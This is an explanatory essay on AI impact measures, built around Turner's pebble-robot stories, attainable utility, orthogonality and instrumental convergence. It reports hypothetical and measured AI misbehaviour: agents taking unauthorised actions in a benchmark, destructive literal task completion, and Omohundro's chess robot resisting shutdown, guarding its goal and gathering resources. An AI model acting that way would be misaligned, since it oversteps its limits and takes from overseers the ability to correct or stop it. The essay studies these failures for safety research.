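# Would Agents with Alien Values Agree on What Counts as High Impact?

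## Why would anyone want a measure of impact that does not depend on values?

In AI safety research, the *impact* of an event is how big a deal it is for some agent, meaning anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. An *impact measure* is a quantity that designers could penalize an AI system for increasing, so that it does its job while keeping its effects on the world small. Researchers began to work out such measures in the 2010s. People judge impact by what happens to the things they care about, so researchers soon faced the question of whether a being that cared about none of those things would ever judge an event as people do. Some writers argue that it would, because an asteroid strike is a big deal for almost any agent underneath it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this with imaginary robots that value only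 pebbles.

If nearly every agent would agree on what counts as high impact, designers might be able to define impact for a machine without first defining what humans want, which has turned out to be very hard.

### Side effects

Simple goals leave out almost everything people care about. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) considers three instructions that sound harmless: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, and cure this person's cancer. A weak system would probably carry them out as people intend. But shutting down the internet would also stop the spam, and killing the patient would also destroy the tumour. The instructions don't rule out such unwelcome solutions, and a more capable system could carry out more of them.

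*Low impact*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, gives Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of an AI whose task is to paint all cars pink. The AI could release self-replicating nanomachines that coat every car and then keep copying themselves. This would fully complete the task as stated, but it would damage everything the task did not mention.

Present-day systems produce the same kind of failure on a much smaller scale. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each containing a trap such as an ambiguous request or a tempting wrong target. It counts a violation when an agent does the task but also takes an action that nobody authorised. This happened in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 38.8% of runs on the ambiguous tasks. Because the testers planted the traps, these are not rates for ordinary office use. Models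 with comparable success at the tasks differed by a factor of 4.7 in how often they took unauthorised actions, so finishing a job and leaving everything else alone seem to be separate skills.

One remedy is to add prohibitions to the instruction, such as "cure the cancer, but don't kill anyone, imprison anyone, or make people unhappy." Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the list has to grow with the system's power. Because it is a blacklist, it also gives no protection when the system becomes able to affect something nobody thought to list. Their alternative is a *low-impact agent*, an AI system that reaches its goal while avoiding large side effects of any kind, including ones its designers never imagined.

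They write the idea as an equation:

U = u − μR

Here u is an ordinary *utility function*, which encodes the task by giving each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. R is the impact measure, μ sets how heavily impact counts, and the agent chooses whatever makes U largest. Suppose, with invented numbers for the pink cars, that μ is 1 and u can never exceed 1. Ordinary spray guns miss a few cars, so u is 0.95, and they disturb little, so R is 0.1 and U is 0.85. The nanomachines miss nothing, so u is 1, but R is 50 and U is −49. The agent therefore chooses the spray guns. The utility function needs a ceiling because, if u could rise without limit (a point for every paperclip, say), enough paperclips would outweigh any amount of impact. And μ must not be too large, or the agent will do nothing except minimise the penalty.

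R compares the world with a baseline, which for Armstrong and Levinstein is the world where nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. The hard part is defining what makes two worlds close.

### Why "important" is harder to define than "any"

If R counted only bad effects, it would depend on human values, because "bad" and "important" are *value-laden*. Arbital's *Value-laden* uses the term for any concept that an agent could not use reliably without a great deal of detailed knowledge about what humans want. Suppose a cancer drug raises a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%. Probably nobody would mind. If it raised her serotonin by 5% and her moods changed noticeably, most people would call that an important side effect. A system could predict both changes perfectly without being able to tell which of them the patient would want to hear about. People overlook this difficulty because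 the knowledge is built into them, so "just avoid the bad side effects" sounds like a simple instruction.

"Avoid side effects" might be a short instruction to specify. Arbital points out that a library of every possible book contains less information than a library of one book, because "all of them" fully describes the first, while a description of the second has to spell out the book. Similarly, the category of all side effects might have a simple boundary that a machine could learn from modest training, even though the side effects humans mind have a complicated one. The broad category contains the narrow one, so an agent that keeps all its effects small also keeps the harmful ones small. However, it would also flag effects people don't mind, such as those involving thyroid hormone, and a human operator would have to approve them.

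This was a hope, and Arbital presents it as one: nobody knew how to state the simple core, if there is one.

### A backup that fails along with the original

AI developers already try to teach systems what people want, which is called value learning. A natural reply is that the impact measure could use whatever the system has learned.

Turner argued in 2018 that an impact measure is useful only if value learning goes wrong, because a system that has learned the right values already wants what people want. But if the measure relies on the learned values, it will contain the same mistakes. *Reframing Impact*, the sequence of illustrated posts that Turner began in 2019, calls a safeguard "pointless" if it fails because the main thing does. For example, a system might learn most human preferences but miss that people care about their moods. Its goal would then give serotonin no weight, and neither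 would a penalty based on the same learned preferences, so the penalty would not correct the error.

He also argued that anyone who could reliably measure how bad any change is by human standards would hardly need to use that measure as a penalty. They could flip its sign and tell an agent to maximise the result, and the agent would have human values. Building the penalty would therefore be as hard as giving an agent human values.

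The argument is strong against a measure that depends entirely on learned values and weaker against one that depends on them a little. A rough model of human preferences might still catch gross disasters, and Turner allowed for measures that depend only partly on such a model. His point was that such a measure will be wrong at least to the extent that the model is. A designer who doubts the model therefore has good reason to look for a measure that doesn't use it.

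### Counting physical change

A measure of how much the world physically changes might not depend on values, but every action changes everything. Even twitching a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that will eventually disturb atoms on the other side of the galaxy very slightly. If the penalty R counts the things an action affects, all actions get the same maximal score, so the penalty cancels out of every comparison and the agent behaves as though it had none. Worse, a simple system with a crude model of the world might not recognize these effects, so it could behave well in testing and stop behaving well once its understanding of physics improved.

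Armstrong and Levinstein's main proposal is to describe the world coarsely, through millions or billions of varied quantities such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took over the planet could hardly avoid disturbing some of these quantities. Their impact measure, R, is the largest difference between the probability of any combination of values of these quantities if the AI is on and its probability if the AI is off. But somebody has to choose the quantities, and Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, doubt that they can be chosen on physical grounds alone. They repeat the example of an AI whose actions push the Earth very slightly off balance, so that within a billion years the planets have moved well away from their expected orbits. Measured by displaced mass, this is a far larger impact than killing every human. Naiff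 and Goel conclude that a measure has to specify which changes are relevant to humans.

The pink cars example leads to the same conclusion. People will notice that their cars are pink, and the designers are happy with that, but they don't want the paint to replicate. Both are further consequences of a finished task, and the plainest difference between them is that people are fine with one and not the other, which is a value judgement.

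Another suggestion in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper avoids both the atoms and the list of quantities. It uses a large set of different utility functions and measures how much the expected score of each depends on whether the AI is on or off. If none of the scores depends much on this, the AI has low impact. None of the functions has to be the human one, though the hope is that the set includes something close to it. Impact is then a matter of how much the AI's effects would matter to agents with many different goals, rather than how much moved.

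This approach has its own problem, because every change, even moving a teacup slightly, matters to some possible agent. If the set of agents is wide enough and one objection is enough to make a change high impact, everything counts as high impact again. The approach distinguishes catastrophes from trivial changes only if agents with very different goals tend to react to the same events.

### The orthogonality thesis

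There is a well-known reason to expect that they would not. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, not wisdom in choosing the ends. A brilliant mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about making paperclips. He allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

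Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* argues that if an alien credibly offered people a million dollars for each paperclip, they would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning. The weak form of the thesis is only that such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that its mind need not be twisted or inefficient in any way. Neither form is a forecast of what engineers will build.

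Bostrom argues that a capable system need not acquire decent values on its own, and that goals can differ almost without limit. The first claim is why people want a safeguard, and the second makes it hard to see what safeguard could work for every goal. He also notes that a creature that evolved on another planet would quite likely care about food, injury, predators and its young, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these even slightly. So if a biological alien also dreads an asteroid strike, that may show only that evolution gave it tastes like ours. An agent that wants only pebbles is a harder test of whether a measure of impact is independent of values.

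*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects Bostrom's separation of intelligence from values as unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay of April 2026, accepts that a genius paperclip maker could exist but argues that it would not last, because its author expects competition and self-improvement to shift goals towards valuing intelligence itself. The essay argues largely by analogy with evolution, and it lists observations that would count against its claim but reports none. If the critics are right, the agents that actually come to exist will have more in common than Bostrom's thesis suggests, and agreement among them will be less surprising. That agreement would also be a narrower result, because it would no longer hold regardless of what the agents want.

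### Turner's list

In September 2018 Turner set out sixteen requirements for an impact measure. He wrote that a good measure should work with any goal and should penalise large and irreversible changes more than small and reversible ones. It should not reward an agent for undoing its own good work. For example, an agent might earn a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt and then put it back to be smashed, so that the world ends up as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. A good measure should also be *value-agnostic*. Measuring the share of initially reachable states that are still reachable would meet this requirement, but using a neural network that compares two states and outputs how much "bad change" took place would not.

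Another item was that the measure should work in any environment a computer could simulate. Turner's reason was that one imagines a definition of impact that "we and aliens" would agree on, or even intelligent patterns in the Game of Life, a mathematical world of square cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. He gave no argument for this. Since he was discussing environments, his aliens might also live under different physics, so this is a stronger requirement than agreement between creatures that differ only in what they want.

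By the end of July 2020, Turner had added a note saying that he no longer endorsed grading impact measures by his list of good properties, and he referred readers to *Reframing Impact* instead. A commenter had shown him that a useless measure could arguably meet nearly every requirement on the list. If an agent's utility never exceeds 1 and it gets 0 for doing nothing, a penalty of 2 for any other course of action ensures that it always does nothing. Turner came to prefer asking directly how an AI with a faulty goal ruins things for people, whether by preventing them from getting what they want or by gaining so much power that they can no longer correct it.

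Turner kept the aim behind the value-agnostic item. *Reframing Impact* still looks for a safeguard that assumes nothing about the AI's objective, and for a definition of catastrophe that does not refer to human values in particular. But the sequence starts by asking why anyone thinks some things are big deals. The list assumed that humans and aliens could agree on which things are. Turner's pebble stories test that assumption by asking whether agents that share our planet but none of our values would have reason to call any of the same events a big deal.

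## What happens in the stories of the pebbles, the distant planet and the asteroid?

Turner tells these stories near the start of *Reframing Impact*, in cartoons with handwritten captions. People can easily judge that some things are big deals, but they can't easily tell how they reach that judgement. So Turner describes three situations, tells readers to spend three minutes imagining them vividly, and then asks how big a deal each event is from the character's point of view. He hopes to find the rule behind the answers by comparing them.

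### Pebbles into obsidian

XYZ is a robot from the planet Pebblia, the home of the Pebblehoarders. Collections of pebbles matter to it morally, roughly as other people's lives matter to humans. One day all the pebbles turn into blocks of obsidian, which every Pebblehoarder knows are worthless.

To a human, some stones have become other stones, but XYZ feels that everything important has gone and the universe is dead. Turner compares this to the despair a human might feel on seeing the Earth shatter. Turner made the Pebblehoarders robots partly to show how pointless the change looks from outside.

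The size of the loss depends on what XYZ believes. Pebblehoarders could make more pebbles, so their civilisation might recover, but if XYZ doesn't know this, the loss feels complete. One reader added that Pebblia holds a minuscule part of the universe's matter, and Pebblehoarders could in time turn the rest into pebbles too. On that view, the disaster barely affects their long-run prospects, and a well-informed Pebblehoarder would be much less upset than XYZ.

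The loss also depends on what a Pebblehoarder values. Turner imagines a colony of them. If the colonists care about the total number of pebble collections in existence, the news from Pebblia is terrible. If they care only about their own collections, it doesn't matter to them. A human living on Pebblia would probably worry too, but about how the Pebblehoarders would treat humans.

### Torture on Iniron

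Very far from Earth there is a planet called Iniron. One day people on Earth learn that humans there are now suffering torture.

Turner expects his readers to feel an urge to help, but XYZ feels none because no pebbles are at stake. Moving XYZ to Iniron wouldn't make it sympathetic. It would only start to consider how the torture affected its own concerns, for example whether the torturers also smash pebble collections.

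This story reverses the roles in the pebble story, but it is harder to accept. A robot that grieves over stones can seem funny, whereas torture seems like something that ought to move anyone. Turner doesn't deny that it ought to, but he argues that an agent which values only pebbles would not treat the news as a big deal. The story also shows that people on Earth care about what happens on Iniron even though it doesn't threaten them.

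### An asteroid strikes the Earth

In the pebble and torture stories, one character is horrified and the other is indifferent, but in the asteroid story they can agree. Turner asks readers to work out how big a deal the asteroid strike is for four characters: you on Earth, XYZ on Earth, you on Pebblia and XYZ on Pebblia. His verdicts and reasons follow.

| | On Earth | On Pebblia |
|---|---|---|
| You | A big deal. The asteroid kills you, along with people and places you care about. | A big deal. You are safe, but people would feel the loss of the Earth from anywhere in the universe. |
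| XYZ | A big deal. A dead robot can't hoard pebbles. | Not a big deal. XYZ is out of harm's way, and no pebbles that it cares about are at risk. |

Three of the four cells have the same verdict, but only the Earth column is evidence that agents with different goals agree. The human on Pebblia minds about the asteroid because she cares about the victims, which is also why humans on Earth mind about Iniron. XYZ doesn't care about the victims, so it minds only when the asteroid is heading towards it.

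Even on Earth, the agreement is limited. The human would mind both her own death and the loss of everything else she loves, while XYZ would mind only its own death. Both would call the strike a big deal, but not necessarily an equally big one. A mother, for example, might mind losing her children more than dying herself.

The verdicts also depend on where the asteroid lands and how much damage it does. One reader found the answer unsatisfying because he hadn't known whether the asteroid landed near the characters or caused a wider catastrophe. He added that a strike might destroy pebbles or make new ones. If a small asteroid fell in an empty desert, XYZ and the human would probably agree that it was no big deal. The story works only if the asteroid will kill XYZ or leave it unable to act.

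A reader commenting on a later story, in which the sun explodes, wrote that if the world switched off without warning, life would go on as usual until the last moment and nobody would feel any impact. The same is true of a sudden asteroid strike. So "a big deal for XYZ" has to mean that XYZ would judge the strike to be a big deal if it considered it beforehand, since XYZ wouldn't exist afterwards to feel bad about it. This fits Turner's instructions to judge the event from each character's position.

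### A traffic jam and an exploding sun

Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, added some cases in which the characters need not differ in their goals at all.

A traffic jam matters a lot to commuters who are running late and to hardly anyone else. Turner draws the jam next to a driver enjoying music alone on an open road. The two drivers could have the same goals, down to the time they want to arrive. They differ in their *vantage point*, which includes an agent's place, time, body and means, but not its goals. One reader argued that the jam is mostly bad for the same reason as the asteroid, since it gets in the way of nearly anyone stuck in it. A Pebblehoarder driving to a pebble sale would be as frustrated as a surgeon driving to a hospital.

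Turner then asks readers to imagine that the sun explodes as a supernova, although it is too light to do so in reality. The explosion would be a big deal to almost any agent on Earth, but to an alien dozing on a distant planet, it looks like a bright star. A supernova releases vastly more energy than an asteroid strike, yet it is no big deal to the alien, which is another reason not to measure impact by physical change.

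In the last case, some people grew up expecting the sun to explode. Learning that it won't would be a very big deal for them, and a welcome one. The same fact has no impact on everyone else, because they always expected the sun to go on shining. Turner concludes that impact is comparative, meaning it depends on a difference or change and not on how things are in themselves.

Turner draws three lessons from all this, and each of them rests on a pair of cases that differ in only one respect:

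- Impact depends on *values*. A human and XYZ can stand side by side on Pebblia and watch the same pebbles change, and only XYZ is devastated.
- Impact depends on *vantage point*. XYZ has the same goal on Earth and on Pebblia, and the asteroid matters to it only on Earth.
- Impact depends on *what the agent expected*. People who want the same things and live under the same sun react differently to the news that it won't explode.

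### Why surprise is not enough

An event can be a big surprise without being a big deal, though the lesson about expectations might suggest the two are the same, and one reader proposed that they are. The discussion under Turner's next post, *Attainable Utility Theory*, contains a good counterexample. A passenger gets into a taxi and names an address. The driver couldn't have predicted the address, and it determines everything he does for the next half hour. But if he has no preference between destinations, learning it makes him no better or worse off. The reader who described this case found it natural to call the announcement impactful. Turner replied that the driver has learned something, but that it doesn't feel impactful in the sense he has in mind.

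In Turner's sense, a big deal has to be good or bad for the agent and different from what the agent expected. He explains both features in the post by saying that people feel impact when something changes how well they can get what they want.

The reader with the taxi driver also doubted the verdict about people who had been expecting the sun to explode. He suggested that when a doomsday cult outlives its predicted date, its members wonder what to do now more than they feel they have gained something. Turner was puzzled, and asked whether it wouldn't be a big deal to learn that you and your family were not going to die within a week or so.

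Another reader described a distant planet that nobody on Earth can affect, where the inhabitants' joy and suffering cancel out exactly by his own moral standards. He said its destruction would still feel like a big deal to him, even though nothing had got better or worse by his values. Turner said it would not feel impactful to him at all.

Turner acknowledged that his evidence was informal. He had asked his friends strange questions in advance, and he wrote that the intuitions had carried over to the 20 or so people he had shown the first part of the series. That's a small group, and friends may think alike. He accepted that some of his conclusions might hold only for people like him, but said this would not be fatal because he was looking for an impact measure, not a law of human psychology.

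The disputed cases are mostly about whether an event *feels* impactful when the agent's prospects are hard to imagine or haven't changed. They do little to undermine the claim that XYZ has a reason to avoid an approaching asteroid, because that claim doesn't depend on XYZ having feelings.

### Value impact and objective impact

Turner summarises what the stories have in common with an equation:

Impact = value impact + objective impact

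*Value impact* is what matters to agents with goals like yours, such as XYZ's loss of its pebbles. *Objective impact* is what matters to agents in general, whatever their goals. Turner's example is the asteroid, which he calls a meteor here, hitting the Earth. The plus sign means that a single event can have both kinds of impact. The equation has no units, and at this stage Turner gives no way to calculate either term.

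Turner shows this with a promotion at work. The promotion has value impact because the person cares about the new position, which an agent with other goals might not want at all. It also has objective impact because the extra cash can be used for lots of things. Turner then asks readers to divide up the impact of something that recently happened to them in the same way.

For a human on Earth, the asteroid has both kinds of impact, because it will kill her and destroy what she loves. If she is on Pebblia, it has only value impact. The torture on Iniron has only value impact for people on Earth, but not for the prisoners, since almost any agent would find it hard to pursue its goals while captive and in agony. If XYZ were one of the prisoners, and the torture worked on robots, XYZ would have as much reason to escape as anyone.

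Some events are harder to classify. One reader gave the example of his admission to a PhD programme at Berkeley, which had felt like a big deal. It mattered because it let him learn more about AI alignment and live near his friends. He didn't value being a PhD student there for its own sake, and the admission wasn't mainly useful to agents in general, although the stipend would help anyone a little. He compared it to a $100 voucher that works in only one chain of shops and can't be given to anyone else.

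This case shows that value impact can include changes in things an agent values as means, not just as ends. A place at Berkeley was a means to his goals, but not to most goals. Turner told a different reader that value impact depends on the ability to pursue one kind of goal in particular, while objective impact depends on the ability to pursue goals in general.

That makes the distinction a matter of degree, and an event might matter to half of all possible agents, or to a tenth of them. Turner declined to name a cutoff. He thought that any natural event would affect either a very high or a very low percentage of agents, and that the exceptions would be artificial, such as a device that shuts down every agent whose goal, written out in code, begins with a zero. He offered no count to support this guess. The voucher doesn't fit it very well, because many agents could use something from the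 shop, but many others could not.

### What "objective" does not mean

Objective impact, as Turner uses the term, doesn't depend on what an agent wants, but it does depend on where the agent is. If somebody finds $100, he writes, the find matters to agents at that point in space and time whatever their goals, but it has no objective impact on the rest of the universe.

A second reader objected that cash might be useless on Pebblia if the Pebblehoarders trade in pebbles, so calling it useful to "agents in general" assumes an economy that accepts cash. Turner agreed, saying that resources matter because of the possibilities they open up, and that this depends heavily on context. So the $100 matters to almost any agent *in that place*, where "place" includes the shops, the laws and other people's willingness to accept banknotes. The asteroid example depends much less on context, because being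 crushed would be harmful in almost any surroundings.

Turner confirmed a reader's suggestion that "objective" refers to how general an impact is across agents, not to the objective state of the world. The term does not mean "morally important" either. By Turner's definition, the torture on Iniron has no objective impact on people on Earth, but few of them would conclude that it matters less than someone's $100.

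He also says "almost any agent" rather than "every agent". An agent that values all outcomes equally would not mind the asteroid, but he sets such agents aside as contrived.

### The Pebblesorters

Turner took the idea for his pebble-lovers from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had used similar creatures eleven years earlier to make a different point. *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the Pebblesorters, a species whose passion is to build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones. They can't explain what makes a heap correct, so they rely on intuition, which works well for small heaps and badly for large ones.

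A heap is correct if it contains a prime number of pebbles, a number divisible only by 1 and itself. The reader can work out this rule, but the Pebblesorters have missed it. An early leader called Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his successors came to feel that it was wrong only centuries later (91 is 7 times 13). Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. It ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, two numbers that multiply to 1,957, and everyone somehow found this persuasive.

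The Pebblesorters are about to build artificial intelligence. A minority, the Heap Relativists, warn that the machines may favour different heaps, perhaps even heaps of 8. Most Pebblesorters think this is absurd. They reason that smarter civilisations have always built better heaps, so a mind the size of a planet will see which heaps are correct, and a mind that prefers heaps of 8 must be too stupid to be dangerous. So they go ahead at full speed.

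The parable is aimed at people who expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to discover the right morality for itself. An early comment on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* took its main point to be that this belief is dangerous because an AI's builders will think they needn't program it to be friendly. Other readers drew the further lesson that the Pebblesorters should have worked out their own rule and programmed it into their AI. That is closer to the LessWrong forum's wiki summary, quoted in a 2012 rerun of the post, which calls it a parable about a society that doesn't understand its own values.

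As one commenter objected, a superintelligence would probably notice easily that the Pebblesorters were talking about prime numbers, but that helps only if its builders have given it the goal of making whatever heaps the Pebblesorters consider correct. Yudkowsky imagines Biko building an AI to make as many heaps of 91 as possible. The AI could work out that 91 is 7 times 13 and that later Pebblesorters would be appalled, but it would still have no reason to stop.

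Yudkowsky uses similar creatures for much the same purpose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, in which intelligent aliens care about the exact number of stones in their nests. The book argues that most powerful AIs, if developers built them by anything like current methods, would not choose a future full of happy, free people, just as most alien species would not choose homes with a large prime number of stones. A contributor to LessWrong's *iabied misc discussion thread* quoted this argument and replied that a narrow target is easier to miss than a broad one, but that this alone doesn't prove AI developers will miss it.

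Yudkowsky's creatures therefore illustrate how much minds can disagree, and Turner uses similar creatures to find something they would agree on. The two points are compatible, because a Pebblesorter and a human will never agree about whether a heap of 8 is wicked, but both have reason to get out of the way of an asteroid. Turner found this surprising. He wrote that people who work on AI alignment are used to hearing that no argument will persuade every possible mind, and the existence of things that are important whatever one's goals suggested to him that this perspective was incomplete.

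### The argument, step by step

Turner tells stories and leaves readers to draw much of the conclusion themselves. Written out, the reasoning that leads from XYZ to a safeguard for AI systems looks like this:

1. An event is a big deal for an agent if it greatly changes how well the agent can get what it wants, compared with what the agent expected.
2. XYZ cares about pebbles and nothing else, and humans care about other things.
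3. A large asteroid kills any agent in its way, and a dead agent can't pursue any goal.
4. So the asteroid is a big deal for a human on Earth and also for XYZ on Earth, although their goals have nothing in common.
5. The reasoning in step 3 doesn't depend on pebbles or on anything humans value, so it applies to almost any agent in the same position.
6. So some events are a big deal for almost any agent in a given position, whatever its goals. These events have objective impact.
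7. Designers could recognise such events without first describing what humans want.
8. An AI system that avoided causing such events would leave most of what humans care about intact.
9. So designers could protect people by giving an AI system an impact measure that contains no human values.

The stories support steps 1 to 6. A designer would also need steps 7 and 8, which the stories support much less. The Iniron story even counts against step 8, because the torture matters enormously to people on Earth and not at all to XYZ.

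The argument in the stories depends mostly on step 5, which moves from one imaginary robot to nearly every possible agent. It's easy to accept that XYZ would mind dying, but XYZ is strange only in *what* it wants. It wants to have something and keep it, as humans often do, and it has to continue to exist to do that.

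## Why do such different agents agree about the asteroid?

After the stories of the asteroid, the traffic jam and the exploding sun, Turner gives his readers fifteen minutes to find one sentence of everyday language that explains every case, for both XYZ and humans. As with the taxi driver, his answer is that people feel impact when something changes how well they expect to get what they want. He uses *attainable utility* to mean how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its current situation.

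The asteroid leaves XYZ with almost no ability to hoard pebbles and a human with almost no ability to raise her children or finish her novel. The two want different things but need some of the same means, such as a working body and a place to use it.

### How an agent judges what it can attain

In Turner's account, an agent judges its prospects by the best plan open to it. Suppose someone has a free afternoon and could go hiking, buy groceries or relax at home. If the trail closes, she loses something only if hiking was her best plan. If she was going to stay at home anyway, her ability to get what she wants is unchanged.

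Turner adds that people judge their prospects by how well they expect to do, given how they expect to act, rather than by the best thing they could possibly do. People could pick next week's winning lottery numbers, for example, but that possibility doesn't make them feel rich. He compares the feeling of impact to the *temporal-difference error* in machine learning, which is roughly the gap between a system's earlier estimate of its future reward and its updated estimate.

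One can also ask how well an agent could achieve a goal it doesn't have. Turner imagines someone choosing where to build a settlement, who asks how plentiful the trade goods are, whether there is clean water, and how fertile the soil is. Each answer is an attainable utility for a different goal, and she may not yet know which goal she will care about most. If she farms the land and fouls the river, she can grow food more easily, but has a harder time finding water to drink. Turner calls the attainable utilities for all kinds of goals, taken together, the attainable utility landscape. An event with objective impact changes a large part of this landscape at once.

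The agents can agree even if they picture the world differently. Turner points out that readers judge how XYZ would react without wondering how XYZ sees the world. He also asks them to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus, and then receiving it with no idea what anything is made of. He predicts that the bonus will feel the same both times. A robot with a very strange theory of matter could still work out that it is about to lose its pebbles.

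One reader worried that the explanation was a tautology, since "a big deal" might simply mean something that affects whether you get what you want. Turner readily agreed. He said he wasn't trying to amaze anyone, but that almost all earlier writing on impact had focused on vases and changes in the world, and had not acknowledged that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want. Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestion to score the AI's effects with many utility functions is a partial exception.

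If the explanation is true by definition, XYZ's reaction to the asteroid is no evidence for it. But it depends on the world, not on a definition, whether a single event can damage the prospects of agents with thousands of unrelated goals.

### An AI, a human and a trout

Turner illustrates this with four goals and three agents on an Earth that a meteor is about to hit. He draws bars showing how well each agent could achieve each goal before and after the strike. The bars have no numbers, so the table below records only whether each agent can achieve each goal.

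| Goal | AI, before | Human, before | Trout, before | All three, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving | Can | Can | Can | Low ability |
| Promoting human value | Can | Can | Cannot | Low ability |
| Building red cubes | Can | Can | Cannot | Low ability |
| Looking at blue things | Can | Can | Can | Low ability |

The table describes how well each agent, given its body and location, would do at a goal if it had that goal, whether or not it does. No trout wants to build red cubes, and few humans do, but the table still includes that goal for both.

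Ten of the twelve combinations get worse when the asteroid hits. The other two belong to the trout, which could not have built red cubes or promoted human value even without the impact, so it loses nothing on either goal. The agreement about the asteroid therefore holds among agents that could have advanced their goals, while a creature with hardly any abilities might have very little to lose.

An event can have objective impact on a place even when no agents are there, in the sense that it would matter to almost any agent whose plans involved that place. Turner notes, for example, that breaking a fish tank destroys a fish's ability to live in it, even if the tank is empty.

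In his flood example, the ocean submerges a forest, so deer can no longer survive there and fish now can. The flood is a big deal for both, but it harms the deer and helps the fish, even though both may want only to survive. The meteor, by contrast, harms deer, fish, humans and robots alike because it destroys conditions that all of their bodies depend on.

### Means that nearly every goal needs

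The idea that very different agents need the same means is older than Turner's stories. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His example is a robot that only wants to play chess.

That sounds harmless, but *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, describes what the robot would do if it became powerful enough. It will try to stop anyone from turning it off, because then it couldn't play chess. It will want more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. It will also protect its goal from tampering. Omohundro compares this with an agent that loves books and takes advice from an arsonist. If the arsonist makes it want to burn books, it will work against everything it used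 to care about. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that the chess robot could use money to pay for chess books and tutors.

Bostrom turned this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that some things would increase an agent's chances of reaching its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five of these things, often called *convergent instrumental goals*: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Some artificial agents may not value their own survival as an end, but most of them would still have a reason to survive, because they could then keep working towards their goals.

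Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. Filing a tax return is useful for many human purposes in modern societies, but nobody has a drive to do it.

Omohundro and Bostrom predicted what agents will try to get, and Turner asks what agents would mind losing. The two are closely related, because if staying in existence raises an agent's chances of achieving nearly any goal, an event that ends its existence lowers them. One reader of Turner's stories suggested that objective impact comes from convergent instrumental goals such as self-preservation and resources. The asteroid takes away all five things on Bostrom's list, since an agent that no longer exists has no intelligence, technology or resources to use and no goals to protect.

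However, an agent can find something useful without finding its loss a big deal. Bostrom's thesis requires only that the thing increase the chances of success, even slightly. A single dollar is useful for most purposes in a country that uses dollars, but few people would be upset to lose one. For almost any agent to call an event a big deal, the event has to take away a large part of what the agent could have done and leave it no good substitute, as an asteroid impact would but a lost wallet would not.

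Substitutes also explain why an AI might take the asteroid more calmly than a human. The asteroid is a big deal for an agent that has everything it needs in one place, but *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* says that a system can protect itself by making copies and spreading them out, so that losing any one copy is less of a catastrophe. The copies would usually still want to preserve themselves, because each is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. But a chess robot with a hundred copies on other planets would lose only a little of its chess-playing if the one on Earth were destroyed.

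Turner uses air travel to explain why such different plans need the same means. If you want to travel quickly to a random place on Earth, you will probably go through an airport. Travellers at an airport want to go to different cities, but if it closes, nearly all of them are stuck.

This is still an informal argument. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Turner discussed why protecting an AI's ability to pursue randomly chosen goals should also protect something people care about. He said that the ability to do one thing often goes together with the ability to do another. If you die, you can do neither, and something that makes you faster probably helps with both. He had no formal explanation for this when he wrote his first paper on the subject in 2019. He wrote the next paper, which contains theorems, partly to find out what about the structure of the world makes this true.

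### A worked example with ten outcomes

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates why removing options produces agreement.

Suppose the future can turn out in ten ways, and an agent can bring about whichever one it likes best. Suppose also that there are many agents whose goals have nothing in common. To represent this, we give each agent a random value for each outcome, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and independent of all the other values. An agent does well because it gets the largest of its ten values. The average of the largest of n such values is n/(n + 1), which for ten outcomes is 10/11, or about 0.91.

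An asteroid now arrives and leaves only one outcome, in which the agent is dead and the world goes on without it. The average value that agents get falls from 0.91 to 0.50, because each now gets a single random number instead of the best of ten. One agent in ten likes this outcome best and loses nothing. The other nine lose about 0.45 on average, half of what they had.

A different event might swap one outcome for another, as when pebbles turn into obsidian. One of the ten outcomes disappears and a new one takes its place, and every agent gives the new one a random value too. This makes eleven outcomes in all, counting the old one and the new one, and each of the eleven is equally likely to be a given agent's favourite:

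- With probability 1/11, the favourite is the outcome that disappeared, so the agent loses.
- With probability 1/11, the favourite is the new outcome, so the agent gains.
- With probability 9/11, the favourite is one of the nine outcomes that stayed, so nothing changes for the agent.

So the swap matters to only 2 agents in 11, one of which gains while the other loses. Both changes are small, about 0.08 on average, because an agent with ten random values usually has a second choice almost as good as its first. The average value over all agents stays at 0.91.

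The agents agree because the asteroid would leave them fewer outcomes to choose from. Nearly all of them lose when their choices disappear, even if they share no goals.

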